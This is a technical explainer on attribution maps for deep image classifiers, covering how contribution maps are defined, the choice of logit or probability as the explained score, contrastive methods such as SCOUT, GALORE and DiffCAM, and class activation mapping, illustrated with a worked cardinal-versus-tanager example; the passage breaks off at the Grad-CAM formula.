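# Attributive explanation in deep vision models: what a regional contribution map claims and how it is defined

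## What an attributive explanation is and what it says

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as species of bird. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose many constants come from training on labelled pictures. Anyone with access can inspect the constants, but it is very hard to tell from them why the classifier chose a particular category for a particular picture. An attributive explanation gives part of the reason as a map of the picture, marking the pixels or regions to which some method credits the classifier's score for a chosen category. The array of numbers behind the map's colours is the contribution map, which researchers also call a heat map, a saliency map or an attribution map.

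*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) calls maps of this kind the dominant form of explanation in computer vision. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) describes a typical use. A network predicts which country a ground-level photograph comes from. An attribution method then scores every pixel for its influence on that prediction, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pixels as candidate visual cues behind it.

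### From picture to category score

The standard example is the convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each kernel produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, and the numbers, called activations, are high where the picture resembles the kernel's pattern. Later layers apply more kernels to the previous layer's channels. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids, commonly by keeping only the largest activation in each two-by-two block.

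*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) uses a network with six convolutional layers and three pooling steps, and gives the usual account of what the layers do. Early layers detect edges, colour transitions and small textures, middle layers combine these into parts of objects, and the last layers produce features that separate the categories. This is what training is expected to produce, but the network's arithmetic does not guarantee that a channel will match anything people have a word for.

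The activations at a given layer form a feature tensor of W × H × D numbers, arranged by width, height and channel. Each location has D activations, one per channel. The locations are coarser than pixels. If the convolutions keep the grid size, three pooling steps reduce a 32 by 32 pixel image to a 4 by 4 grid, so each location corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Because kernels overlap, the activations at a location also depend on pixels outside its block.

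The end of the network turns features into one number per category. In the notation of *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the last layer takes a feature vector z and computes q = Az + c, where A and c hold learned constants. Each entry of q is a logit, the raw score of one category. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, as *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (2026) points out, so they are not probabilities. A further step, softmax, converts them:

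pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. Softmax keeps the ranking of the categories, so the predicted category has both the largest logit and the largest probability. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the category score, which is the output that a map explains, but the choice can change the map.

### The definition

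Wang and Vasconcelos write an attributive explanation as

A(x, y) = a(h_y(x))

where x is the image, y a category, h_y(x) the classifier's score for that category (in their case a probability) and a the attribution function, the rule that produces the map. The formula is shorthand. Read literally, it feeds a single number into a and gets a picture back, which no rule could do. In practice the attribution function needs the inside of the network as well. It usually works on the feature tensor at some chosen layer, and most often uses some variant of the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The output has one number per location. Whatever the D channels held at that location, a single value now stands for all of it.

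The category y is usually the predicted one, but it doesn't have to be. For example, Wang and Vasconcelos compute one map for "Cardinal" and another for "Summer Tanager" from the same photograph of a cardinal.

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines an attributive explanation as one that finds the regions of the image or feature maps that have a large impact on the category score. The paper equates this with what it calls positive explanation, which marks support for the category, as opposed to negative explanation, which marks support for the image not belonging to it.

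Some definitions also include negative contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes attribution maps as usually having two colours, red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) also describes some methods as specifying a positive or negative contribution for each feature. This wider usage seems the better starting point, because an image can contain things that lower a score, and whether it does should be found out from the network rather than ruled out by definition.

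Three other tasks have similar names or produce similar pictures. In the study of human vision, "saliency map" also means a map of where people look. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (2022) describes one whose colours show how long the eye spends at each place, and *DeepFix* (2015) trains a network to predict such fixations. Researchers judge these maps against recordings of people's eye movements. A contribution map describes only the classifier, so it can be correct even if it highlights a patch of sky no person would look at.

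In medical imaging, the task of visual feature attribution is to show all the evidence of a category in an image. *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), a paper on chest X-rays, distinguishes this task from explaining a model's decisions and cites the warning that a classifier may not use every relevant pixel. If a disease shows in both lungs but the classifier's score depends on only one, an accurate contribution map marks only that lung, while a complete map of the disease marks both.

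One can also trace a prediction back to the training images that most influenced it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) illustrates the difference with a zebra. A contribution map may highlight the stripes, but it does not show whether the network learned stripes from zebras or from an unrelated pattern in its training set.

### The bird example

In an example from Wang and Vasconcelos's paper, a network labels a photograph "Cardinal" with a confidence of 0.76, and the contribution map covers the whole bird. The summer tanager is also red, and the two categories differ mostly at the head, where the male cardinal has a black mask around its bill. The map shows that the bird mattered more than the background, but very little about why the label was not "Summer Tanager".

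In a network small enough to work through by hand, the feature tensor has four locations and two channels, one that responds to red plumage and one that responds to the mask. The Cardinal logit weights red by 1 and mask by 2, and the Summer Tanager logit weights red by 1 and mask by −1. Each logit is the average of the weighted sums over the four locations, with no added constant, so a location's contribution is its weighted sum divided by four. At the head, where red is 2 and mask is 3, the contribution to the Cardinal logit is (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 2.

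| Location | Red | Mask | Contribution to Cardinal | Contribution to Summer Tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 3 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Wing | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Body | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 4.5 | 2.25 |

With only these two categories, softmax gives Cardinal a probability of about 0.90, so the classifier predicts Cardinal. The Cardinal column, laid over the picture, is a contribution map.

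The logit in this example is a sum of one term per location, so there is an obvious way to divide it. In a real network, many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the score, and there is no equally obvious way to divide the score. Even in the example, the division assigns credit only to locations in the feature tensor and does not identify which pixels produced the mask activation of 3.

### What "contributes" can mean

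The definitions above use "impact", "influence" and "contribution" interchangeably. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution more strictly, as the decomposition of a single prediction into contributions from each feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists five meanings of "contribution" in the literature on image maps: sensitivity, relevance, local influence, activations of the network's filters, and Shapley values, a game-theoretic scheme for dividing a payoff among players. For someone reading a map, "this region contributes" can mean three different things.

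A regional contribution map may be a claim about local sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes when a pixel or activation changes slightly. In the bird example, one extra unit of mask raises the Cardinal logit by 0.5, and one extra unit of red raises it by 0.25. These rates are the same at every location, including the empty background, so a map of local sensitivity would be flat.

The claim may be about a region's share of the score, meaning the part of the total that a rule assigns to that region. The Cardinal column lists these shares. Shares need a starting point, usually a reference image that stands for absence, such as a black picture. A map has completeness if its shares add up to the score minus the reference image's score. The Cardinal logit is 0 when all activations are zero, and the four shares add up to 4.5, as completeness requires.

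The claim may instead be about a removal effect, which is how much the score changes when the region is replaced with something taken to mean "absent". Setting both head activations to zero lowers the Cardinal logit from 4.5 to 2.5, a removal effect of 2. This equals the head's share only because the toy logit is a sum and absence means zero. If plain red plumage with the body's activations of 6 and 0 replaces the head instead, the logit falls only to 4, and the removal effect is 0.5.

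Ancona and colleagues show that sensitivity and share can rank inputs in opposite order, using a model of two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where C is the capital after ten years. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second, so local sensitivity ranks the second higher. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then $105,000 of the final capital comes from the first and $10,000 from the second, so share ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, since sensitivity shows where to put more money and share shows where the final capital came from. Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want the effect of a feature's presence, which seems right for most uses of a contribution map.

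*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) argues that removal is the principle underlying many attribution methods, including several that never remove anything. This may be a fair description of what the designers had in mind, but it doesn't justify reading the values in a given map as the effects of removing each region. Ancona and colleagues note that methods which pass quantities backwards through the network produce numbers that are hard to relate directly to a change in the output.

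The ambiguity helps explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is surely error, but some must arise because the methods measure different quantities, and would disagree even if they all worked perfectly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heat map should come with a statement of them.

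### How a region contributes

Even if the quantity is settled and the map is accurate, Li and colleagues' natural question remains of "how these regions contribute to the decision". A contribution map assigns credit to locations, so it shows where the contributing regions are. Whether it also shows how they contribute depends on what "how" means, and researchers don't agree on what the maps are for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on their intended purpose. "How" has at least four senses here, and a map can do well on one and badly on the rest.

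**Direction** is the sense closest to Li and colleagues' concern. They treat a category's score as a weighted combination of learned patterns, some of which count for the category and some against it. In a handwritten 7, the acute angle at the top right is evidence for "7", and the horizontal stroke is evidence against "1". Their classifier can show either kind of evidence. In the bird example, the head contributes +2 to Cardinal and −0.25 to Summer Tanager, so direction depends on both the region and the category. Signed maps record direction, which is lost in maps of absolute values, such as the early gradient maps that Ancona and colleagues leave out of their comparison for this reason.

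Negative evidence of this sort always comes from something present in the picture. A missing mask is harder to represent. If the mask activation at the head were 0, the head would contribute 0.5 to each logit, and no negative number would reflect the absence of the mask that a cardinal should have.

**Visual content** is what the network responded to at the marked place. The head's contribution of 2 to the Cardinal logit consists of 0.5 from red and 1.5 from the mask. A bright red head with no mask, with activations of 8 for red and 0 for the mask, would also contribute 2, and the two maps would be identical.

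In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its attribution maps centre on the eyes for three people whom it places in three different age groups. Their analysis attributes one estimate to large irises, another to more visible white of the eye together with the eyebrows, and the third to heavy wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose. In another of their examples, a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head but does not show whether their colour or their shape mattered.

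Better localisation does not solve this problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier whose maps have their centre of mass inside the bird's bounding box in 93.4% of test cases, but acknowledges that the maps show where the decision was made and not which features it used.

**Combination** is about whether a region matters by itself or only together with others. In the bird example, regions don't combine in this way, since each location adds its own term whatever the other three contain. If the score is instead the product of two regions' activations, each equal to 1, then the score is 1 and removing either region brings it to 0. Each region therefore has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the score. Shares that add up to 1, such as a half each, would understate the effect of removing either region. Either pair of numbers is defensible,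 but a reader can't tell from either one that the regions work only as a pair. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature does not leave enough freedom to capture nonlinear interactions. This limitation matters a great deal for images because, as Bacha and George remark, a single pixel carries little information and gets its significance mainly from the pixels around it.

Someone who wants to know what would have made the answer different needs to know the model's **response to change**. In the bird example, erasing the mask but keeping the red at the head lowers the Cardinal logit to 3 and raises the Summer Tanager logit to 3, a tie. Erasing the whole head also produces a tie, at 2.5 each. The Cardinal map assigns 2 to the head, so a reader can work out that erasing the whole head would lower the Cardinal logit to 2.5. But a reader cannot work out from the map what erasing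 only the mask would do, or what would happen to the Tanager logit in either case. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that classifiers which compare parts of a picture with stored examples identify the crucial features but do not specify how to alter them to change the outcome.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature from outside. They argue that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions about where the data came from, which authors rarely state. This distinction needs some care for image classifiers, because anyone can edit the input and run the network again. Setting the mask activation to zero is a valid intervention on the toy classifier, but it does not show what would happen with a photograph of a cardinal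 whose mask someone had painted red, since the paint would probably raise the red activation at the head as well.

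## Choosing which score the map explains

The Cardinal map in the bird example divides up the Cardinal logit. If the score is instead the Cardinal probability, or the Cardinal logit minus the Summer Tanager logit, the same network and picture give a different map. The table uses one attribution function throughout, which multiplies each activation at a location by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, then adds the products over the channels.

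| Location | Cardinal logit | Summer Tanager logit | Cardinal logit minus Summer Tanager logit | Cardinal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 | 0.19 |
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference map marks only the head. Red plumage raises both categories' logits equally, so the wing and body add nothing to the gap of 2.25 between the logits. The logit map correctly marks the wing and body as well, because the body raises the Cardinal logit by 1.5, even though it raises the Summer Tanager logit by the same amount. Elisha and colleagues call a map of one category's score pointwise, because it explains "why Cardinal?", and a map of a difference contrastive, because it explains "why Cardinal rather than Summer Tanager?"

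*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network layer by layer, to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for the two categories are the same, each covering both animals, while a contrastive version marks only the zebra for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) extends Grad-CAM explanations from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the weighted channels.

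### The gradient of a probability

The probability column looks like the difference column scaled down, and with two categories it always will. Raising the logit of category A increases both the numerator and the denominator of its softmax probability, while raising another category's logit increases only the denominator. Differentiating gives

∂p_A/∂q_A = p_A(1 − p_A)  and  ∂p_A/∂q_k = −p_A p_k for every other category k.

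Now write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, and because 1 − p_A is the sum of the other categories' probabilities,

∇p_A = p_A Σₖ p_k (∇q_A − ∇q_k)

With only two categories, A and B, the sum has one term:

∇p_A = p_A p_B ∇(q_A − q_B)

So the gradient of a probability already compares categories. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the many-category version of this result for Grad-CAM maps. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in their *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, describe the result as a contrastive explanation weighted by the rival categories' probabilities. If a classifier gives 0.90 to Cardinal, 0.08 to Summer Tanager and 0.02 to Pine Grosbeak, four fifths of the weight in the Cardinal map falls on the contrast with the tanager and only one fifth on the contrast with the grosbeak, so the map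 reveals little about the grosbeak.

The factor p_A p_B also makes the map fade as confidence rises. It is 0.25 when the two categories are equally probable, about 0.086 in the bird example, 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Most software rescales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, which hides the fading in a single picture, but the fading still affects comparisons between pictures. At extreme confidence, the gradients can also be lost to rounding error. The fading also makes the map incomplete. With all activations at zero, the Cardinal probability is 0.5, so the picture raises it by 0.40, but the probability map adds up to only 0.19.

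Grad-CAM's designers used logits, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use probabilities. They generally favour probabilities, except for methods like Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. For methods that average gradients along a path from a reference image, they expect probabilities to be more robust. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds nearly the opposite in its tests, with methods of the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and path methods doing better on logits. It also criticises attribution papers for seldom making clear which of the two they explain. This disagreement is a good reason to choose the score by what the map is meant to explain rather than by tuning, because the score that does best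 on a benchmark may not be the one that needs explaining.

Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference. This is probably because taking the logarithm divides the gradient by p_A, which is close to 1 when the fading is worst. The log-odds, log(p_A / (1 − p_A)), would remove the fading because it also divides the gradient by 1 − p_A. With two categories, the log-odds is exactly the difference of the logits. Cai proposes another score, ReST, to avoid the limitations of logits and probabilities.

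### A term that every logit shares

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a more serious objection to logit maps. Adding the same function g of the image to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g), so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit, and g can be any function.

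Suppose the toy classifier has a third channel that responds to foliage, with an activation of 12 in the background and 0 elsewhere, and both logits weight it by 1. The background now contributes 12 / 4 = 3 to each logit, which raises the Cardinal logit from 4.5 to 7.5 and the Summer Tanager logit from 2.25 to 5.25. The gap between them is still 2.25, and the Cardinal probability is still 0.90. But the Cardinal logit map is now 2 at the head, 1 at the wing, 1.5 at the body and 3 in the background, so foliage looks like the main reason for the label. The difference map and the probability map do not change.

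Lerma and Lucas did the same to a real network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took VGG19, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, summed all the activations at the top-left location of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the category was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities did not change. Someone could add such a term to a shared model to discredit it, and users would not notice because the output probabilities would stay the same. Training would not remove the added term, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and so has no gradient with respect to it.

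Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", which slightly overstates the case. A logit map of the altered network correctly describes the logit, which does depend on the foliage. But the fact that a region raised the Cardinal logit doesn't imply that the region is why the classifier chose Cardinal. The argument also shows only that logit maps can mislead in this way, not how large the shared term is in ordinary networks.

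Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why the gradients of logits usually look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They treat exp(q_A) as proportional to the joint probability of the image and category A. On that reading, a logit's gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of the category, and adding g changes each picture's implied probability without changing how the network classifies it. To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and added a training term that pulled the implied distribution towards the real distribution of pictures. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy dropped from 78.01% to 72.20%. Weakening the match between the two distributions made the gradients worse. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what makes a picture look like a typical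 cardinal, so red wings belong in it.

A difference of logits avoids both troubles. The shared term cancels in the subtraction, and no factor shrinks the map as confidence grows.

### Multiplying maps: SCOUT and GALORE

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, also produce contrast, but by combining finished maps. (SCOUT is a different system from Li and colleagues' SCOUTER.) They note that an attributive explanation lists everything that counts towards a category. For a truck, the list includes the wheels, hood, seats, steering wheel, flatbed, lights and mirrors. A car has all of these except the flatbed, so the list does little to help someone tell the two apart. Similarly, their attributive map for the cardinal photograph covers the whole bird because every part is evidence for the species, even though most of it is also evidence for similar species. In a later paper, they report that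 Grad-CAM maps on photographs of single birds vary little among the most probable categories.

With exact outlines of the evidence for A and for B, one could simply keep what lies inside the first and outside the second. Attribution maps are too blurred for this when the species are close, so SCOUT adds a map of the classifier's confidence. Its discriminant map is the product, location by location,

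D = a(h_A) · ā(h_B) · a(s)

Here a(h_A) and a(h_B) are the maps for the two categories' probabilities, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The bar marks the complement, the map's largest value minus its value at each location. D is large only where the evidence for A is strong, the evidence for B is weak and the classifier is confident. Wang and Vasconcelos try three versions of s: the largest softmax probability, a certainty score that falls as the probabilities spread across the categories, and an "easiness" score from a second network that learns to predict which pictures are hard to classify.

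A full SCOUT explanation consists of two pictures. The first highlights the regions of the original image where D exceeds a threshold. The second does the same for an image of category B, with the roles of A and B reversed. If the first highlights a cardinal's masked face, the second should highlight a tanager's plain one.

The product works less well than the plain difference on the bird example. With the logit maps from the table, the complement of the Summer Tanager map is 1.75 at the head, 0.5 at the wing, 0 at the body and 1.5 at the background. Multiplying by the Cardinal map gives 3.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The wing still gets a seventh of the head's value, though it favours neither species. The body gets zero only because its value is the largest in the tanager map.

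The confidence map does remove the wing. But in its softmax version, s is the probability of the predicted category, so a(s) is the same map as a(h_A) if both come from the same layer, and the product includes it twice. In the bird example, that map already marks only the head. Red cancels exactly in the toy classifier because both logits give it a weight of 1. Trained weights will rarely match so well, and the remaining differences are probably spread over the whole plumage, which would explain why published maps of a probability cover whole birds. In that case, a separate source of information, such as the easiness network, has more to add.

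Multiplication has the practical advantage of working with any attribution function, including those whose maps have no common unit. Subtraction makes sense only between the scores, or between maps in the same unit, before any rescaling. However, the product's values are not shares of anything, and a region that favours B appears dark instead of showing up as negative evidence.

The later framework, which Wang and Vasconcelos call GALORE, treats the discriminant map as one of several products. Another is the deliberative map, which marks places that could belong to either of two categories:

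I = a(h_A) · a(h_B) · a(1 − s)

The procedure takes the five most probable categories, computes a map for each of the ten possible pairs and keeps the regions above a threshold. Wang and Vasconcelos call each region, together with its pair of categories, an "insecurity". For an image of a glaucous gull, one insecurity covers the legs and belly, which look alike in California and herring gulls. In the bird example, the product of the two logit maps is 2.25 at the body, 1 at the wing and negative at the head, so the method would pick out the red plumage. "Shared" would be a safer word than "insecure" here, because the plumage isn't a cause of doubt. Setting the body's activations to zero leaves the gap between the logits, and therefore the confidence, unchanged.

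### Tests on birds and on people

Wang and Vasconcelos evaluate the maps on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators have marked 15 parts, such as the beak, crown and throat, and described their colour and shape. A part counts as a correct answer for a pair of species if its descriptions differ enough between the two. Wang and Vasconcelos choose the rival species at random to imitate a beginner, and use the prediction of a small network to imitate an advanced user, since the network tends to pick a species that is easy to confuse with the right one.

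Discriminant maps beat ordinary attributive maps for both kinds of user with every confidence score, and the easiness score did best. The gain was larger for advanced users, as expected, because the ordinary maps of similar species overlap most. The choice of attribution function mattered much less. In the GALORE experiments, four more elaborate functions all beat the simple gradient rule by small margins, and none was consistently the best.

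They also compare SCOUT with a method by Goyal and colleagues that searches exhaustively for matching regions in two pictures. On VGG16, a smaller relative of VGG19, SCOUT's precision (the fraction of highlighted parts that count as correct) was 0.84 against 0.76 for beginners and 0.64 against 0.56 for advanced users. SCOUT was also over a thousand times faster. But Wang and Vasconcelos count the most dissimilar 80% of all combinations of part and species pair as correct, so for a random pair of species, a part picked at random would be correct about 80% of the time. This makes 0.84 a modest result. The advanced setting is harder, and the improvement there is more convincing. Both settings measure precision against where annotators say the species differ, which may not be where the classifier finds its evidence.

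The machine-teaching experiment tests whether the maps are useful to people. Students had to tell apart two warblers, *Setophaga citrina* and the Kentucky warbler. Both species vary a good deal in appearance, and colour alone does not separate them. Students first saw 20 pictures and could answer "Don't know", which all of them did. They then studied ten pairs of birds with the discriminant regions lit and the rest darkened, and finally classified 20 pictures without help. Their mean accuracy was 95%, compared with 77% for students who saw the whole pictures lit and 60% for a control group who saw random regions lit without knowing they were random.

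The abstract describes this as an improvement from chance level, but that baseline is inferred from the "Don't know" answers, not measured. The comparison with 77% is more informative because it suggests that pointing out the right regions raises people's scores by 18 percentage points over just looking at the birds. But no group of participants learned from ordinary attributive maps, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of contrast from the benefit of highlighting part of a bird. It also doesn't show how the classifier decides, since highlights taken from a good field guide might teach just as well.

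In a test of the deliberative maps, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw a single region and picked the two species it most likely belonged to from five options. They picked the algorithm's pair for 51.9% of insecurities and 26.3% of random crops of the same size. Random guessing would match the pair 10% of the time. People also seem to find the insecurities hard to assign.

### Questions about groups of categories

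A rival can be a group of categories as well as a single species. Elisha and colleagues classify the questions people ask of a map by reference frame, which is either pointwise or contrastive, and by granularity, which is either one category or a group, such as all dogs or all cars. They define the score to explain for each kind of question in terms of f, the classifier's output for a category. For every kind except the ordinary pointwise one, they also propose a measure of how well a map answers the question.

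| Question | Score to explain | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car? | f(sports car) | existing deletion tests |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | f(sports car) − f(convertible) | Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | f(sports car) − sum of f over the other cars | Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) |
| Why a car? | sum of f over all cars | Pointwise Group Score (PGS) |
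| Why a car and not a truck? | sum of f over cars − sum of f over trucks | Contrastive Group Score (CGS) |

In Elisha and colleagues' worked example for Grad-CAM, f is a logit. Subtracting one logit from another cancels any term that all logits share, but subtracting the sum of nine logits from one logit leaves −8 times that term. The difference between the two sums in the last row also keeps a multiple of the shared term unless the groups are the same size. Using sums of probabilities or averages of logits avoids this problem.

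All four measures are computed by blackening the map's highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the picture in steps of 10%, and combining the changes in probability over the steps. CCS uses a map of what favours category B over category A and measures how far A's probability exceeds B's after those pixels are blackened. CGC averages the fall in the chosen category's probability with the mean rise across its group. PGS is the mean fall across a group, and CGS averages the mean fall in one group with the mean rise in the other.

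Elisha and colleagues applied ten methods to four networks and three sets of photographs. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers, came first on every new measure in every setting. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, its CCS was 25.07, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients, a path method. IIA came third on CDROP, an older contrastive measure. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally mean that the new measures favour IIA, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop.

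They also conclude that questions about groups are easier to answer than questions about single categories, because PGS and CGS values are higher than CGC and CCS values. This doesn't follow, because the four formulas measure different things. The best reported PGS, about 46, is also puzzling. Every group has at least five categories, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall across a group can't exceed 20 percentage points. It seems reasonable to compare methods within one column, but not to compare columns. The paper's taxonomy has more lasting value, since it makes clear that a map can be accurate for one question and useless for another.

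### Comparing pictures instead of scores

The contrast can also be between two pictures. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative network to turn a picture of one category into a similar picture of another, and keeps the result only if the classifier gives the new category a high enough probability, usually at least 0.8. The generated picture then replaces the usual black reference image. In the bird example, the reference might be the same red bird without its mask. Relative to that reference, the Cardinal logit's shares are 1.5 at the head and 0 elsewhere, because nothing else has changed. The map still explains a score of the classifier, but it depends on the generator to change only what matters to the classification.

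Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, do without the category score altogether. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all locations, which gives a feature vector z for the picture, and do the same for every picture in a chosen reference group. They then look for the direction in which z lies furthest from the group's mean μ, relative to the spread within the group. The solution is

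w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where S is a matrix that records how the channels vary within the group, with a small constant added so that the inverse is stable. The map is the sum of the channels, each multiplied by its entry in w. The choice of group sets the question. All other categories together stand for "why this?", a single category stands for "why not that?", and the picture's own category shows what is unusual about it. For handwritten zeros that a classifier had misread, mostly as sixes, the last option highlighted broken loops and stray strokes.

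The argument for the method uses the example of a student who fails a language test. The classifier relies mainly on the writing score, so a gradient explanation attributes the failure to writing. But this student writes as well as the average passing student and falls short only in reading. The example is persuasive, but it is an objection to local sensitivity, not to category scores in general. Multiplying each of the classifier's weights by the student's distance from the average passing student attributes the failure entirely to reading.

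DiffCAM matches or outperforms earlier methods in these comparisons, by margins that vary with the task. It ties with the best earlier method at locating objects in ImageNet photographs. On the CUB-200 test with similar species, its precision is 0.61, against 0.60 for GALORE, and its highlighted parts match better between the two pictures (0.20 against 0.15). On chest X-rays with marked areas of suspected pneumonia, it scores 0.492 on a precision-recall measure, against 0.467 for Grad-CAM.

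A map can score well on all of these tests by marking the object, the distinguishing part or the disease. None of them shows that the classifier relied on what the map marks, and DiffCAM cannot show this either, because w does not depend on the final layer's weights. Suppose the reference tanagers are as red as the cardinal on average, have no mask, and vary independently in the two channels. DiffCAM then marks the cardinal's head. It would mark the head just as strongly if both logits gave the mask a weight of zero, so that the classifier ignored it. Because DiffCAM does not use the final layer's weights, Li, Zhao and colleagues can apply it to networks that have no categories, but for the same reason its map describes how the features differ and does not explain a decision.

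### Matching the score to the question

If the question is why the classifier chose Cardinal (A) over Summer Tanager (B), the natural score is the difference of the two logits. It equals log(p_A / p_B), so it depends only on the classifier's output probabilities. If the question names no rival, the log-odds of the predicted category against all the others serves the same purpose and weights the rivals by their probabilities. Two groups of categories can be compared by the log of the ratio of their total probabilities, which does not change when the same term is added to every logit, whatever the sizes of the groups.

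The probability is the right score when a decision depends on its value, for example when a system refers every case below 0.9 to a person. A region that widens the gap between the logits may then matter very little, because the probability is already close to 1.

Explaining a single logit is harder to justify for a softmax classifier, unless the question is what that logit responds to. Other classifiers give each category its own yes-or-no probability, as many that look for several diseases in one X-ray do. In these classifiers, the logit is already the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and adding any amount to it changes the output.

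A pointwise logit map can also be seen as a contrast with an imaginary category whose logit is the same for every picture. The cardinal's whole body counts in that contrast, as it would against most birds that aren't red, but only the head counts against the tanager. The difference map's value of 2.25 at the head does not show how much of the gap comes from support for Cardinal and how much from evidence against Summer Tanager, so it helps to keep the two logit maps beside it.

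## Crediting locations in the last feature map

Many widely used classifiers, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, compute their logits in the same way as the bird example. After the last convolutional layer, they average each channel over all its locations, a step called global average pooling, and then feed the averages into a single linear layer. This lets us divide the logit exactly among the locations of the last feature tensor, however complicated the earlier layers are.

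### Class activation mapping

Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of channel k at location (i, j), Z for the number of locations, and wₖ and b for the weights and constant that the linear layer uses for the chosen category. The logit is

q = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b

Changing the order of the two sums gives

q = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)] + b

The bracket holds one number per location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) named this array a class activation map, or CAM. Dividing its values by Z gives each location's share of the logit, and these shares add up to q − b. The constant b is not assigned to any location, and Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. The map therefore has completeness, but its reference is a feature tensor of zeros, which may not be producible by any image.

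Older networks such as VGG and AlexNet end in several fully connected layers, in which every location has its own weights. To get CAMs from them, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks on ImageNet. The maps therefore describe the rebuilt networks rather than the originals. The share of pictures whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

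### Grad-CAM and gradient times activation

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps without rebuilding anything. They replaced the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the score over the channel's locations:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂q/∂Aₖ(i, j)

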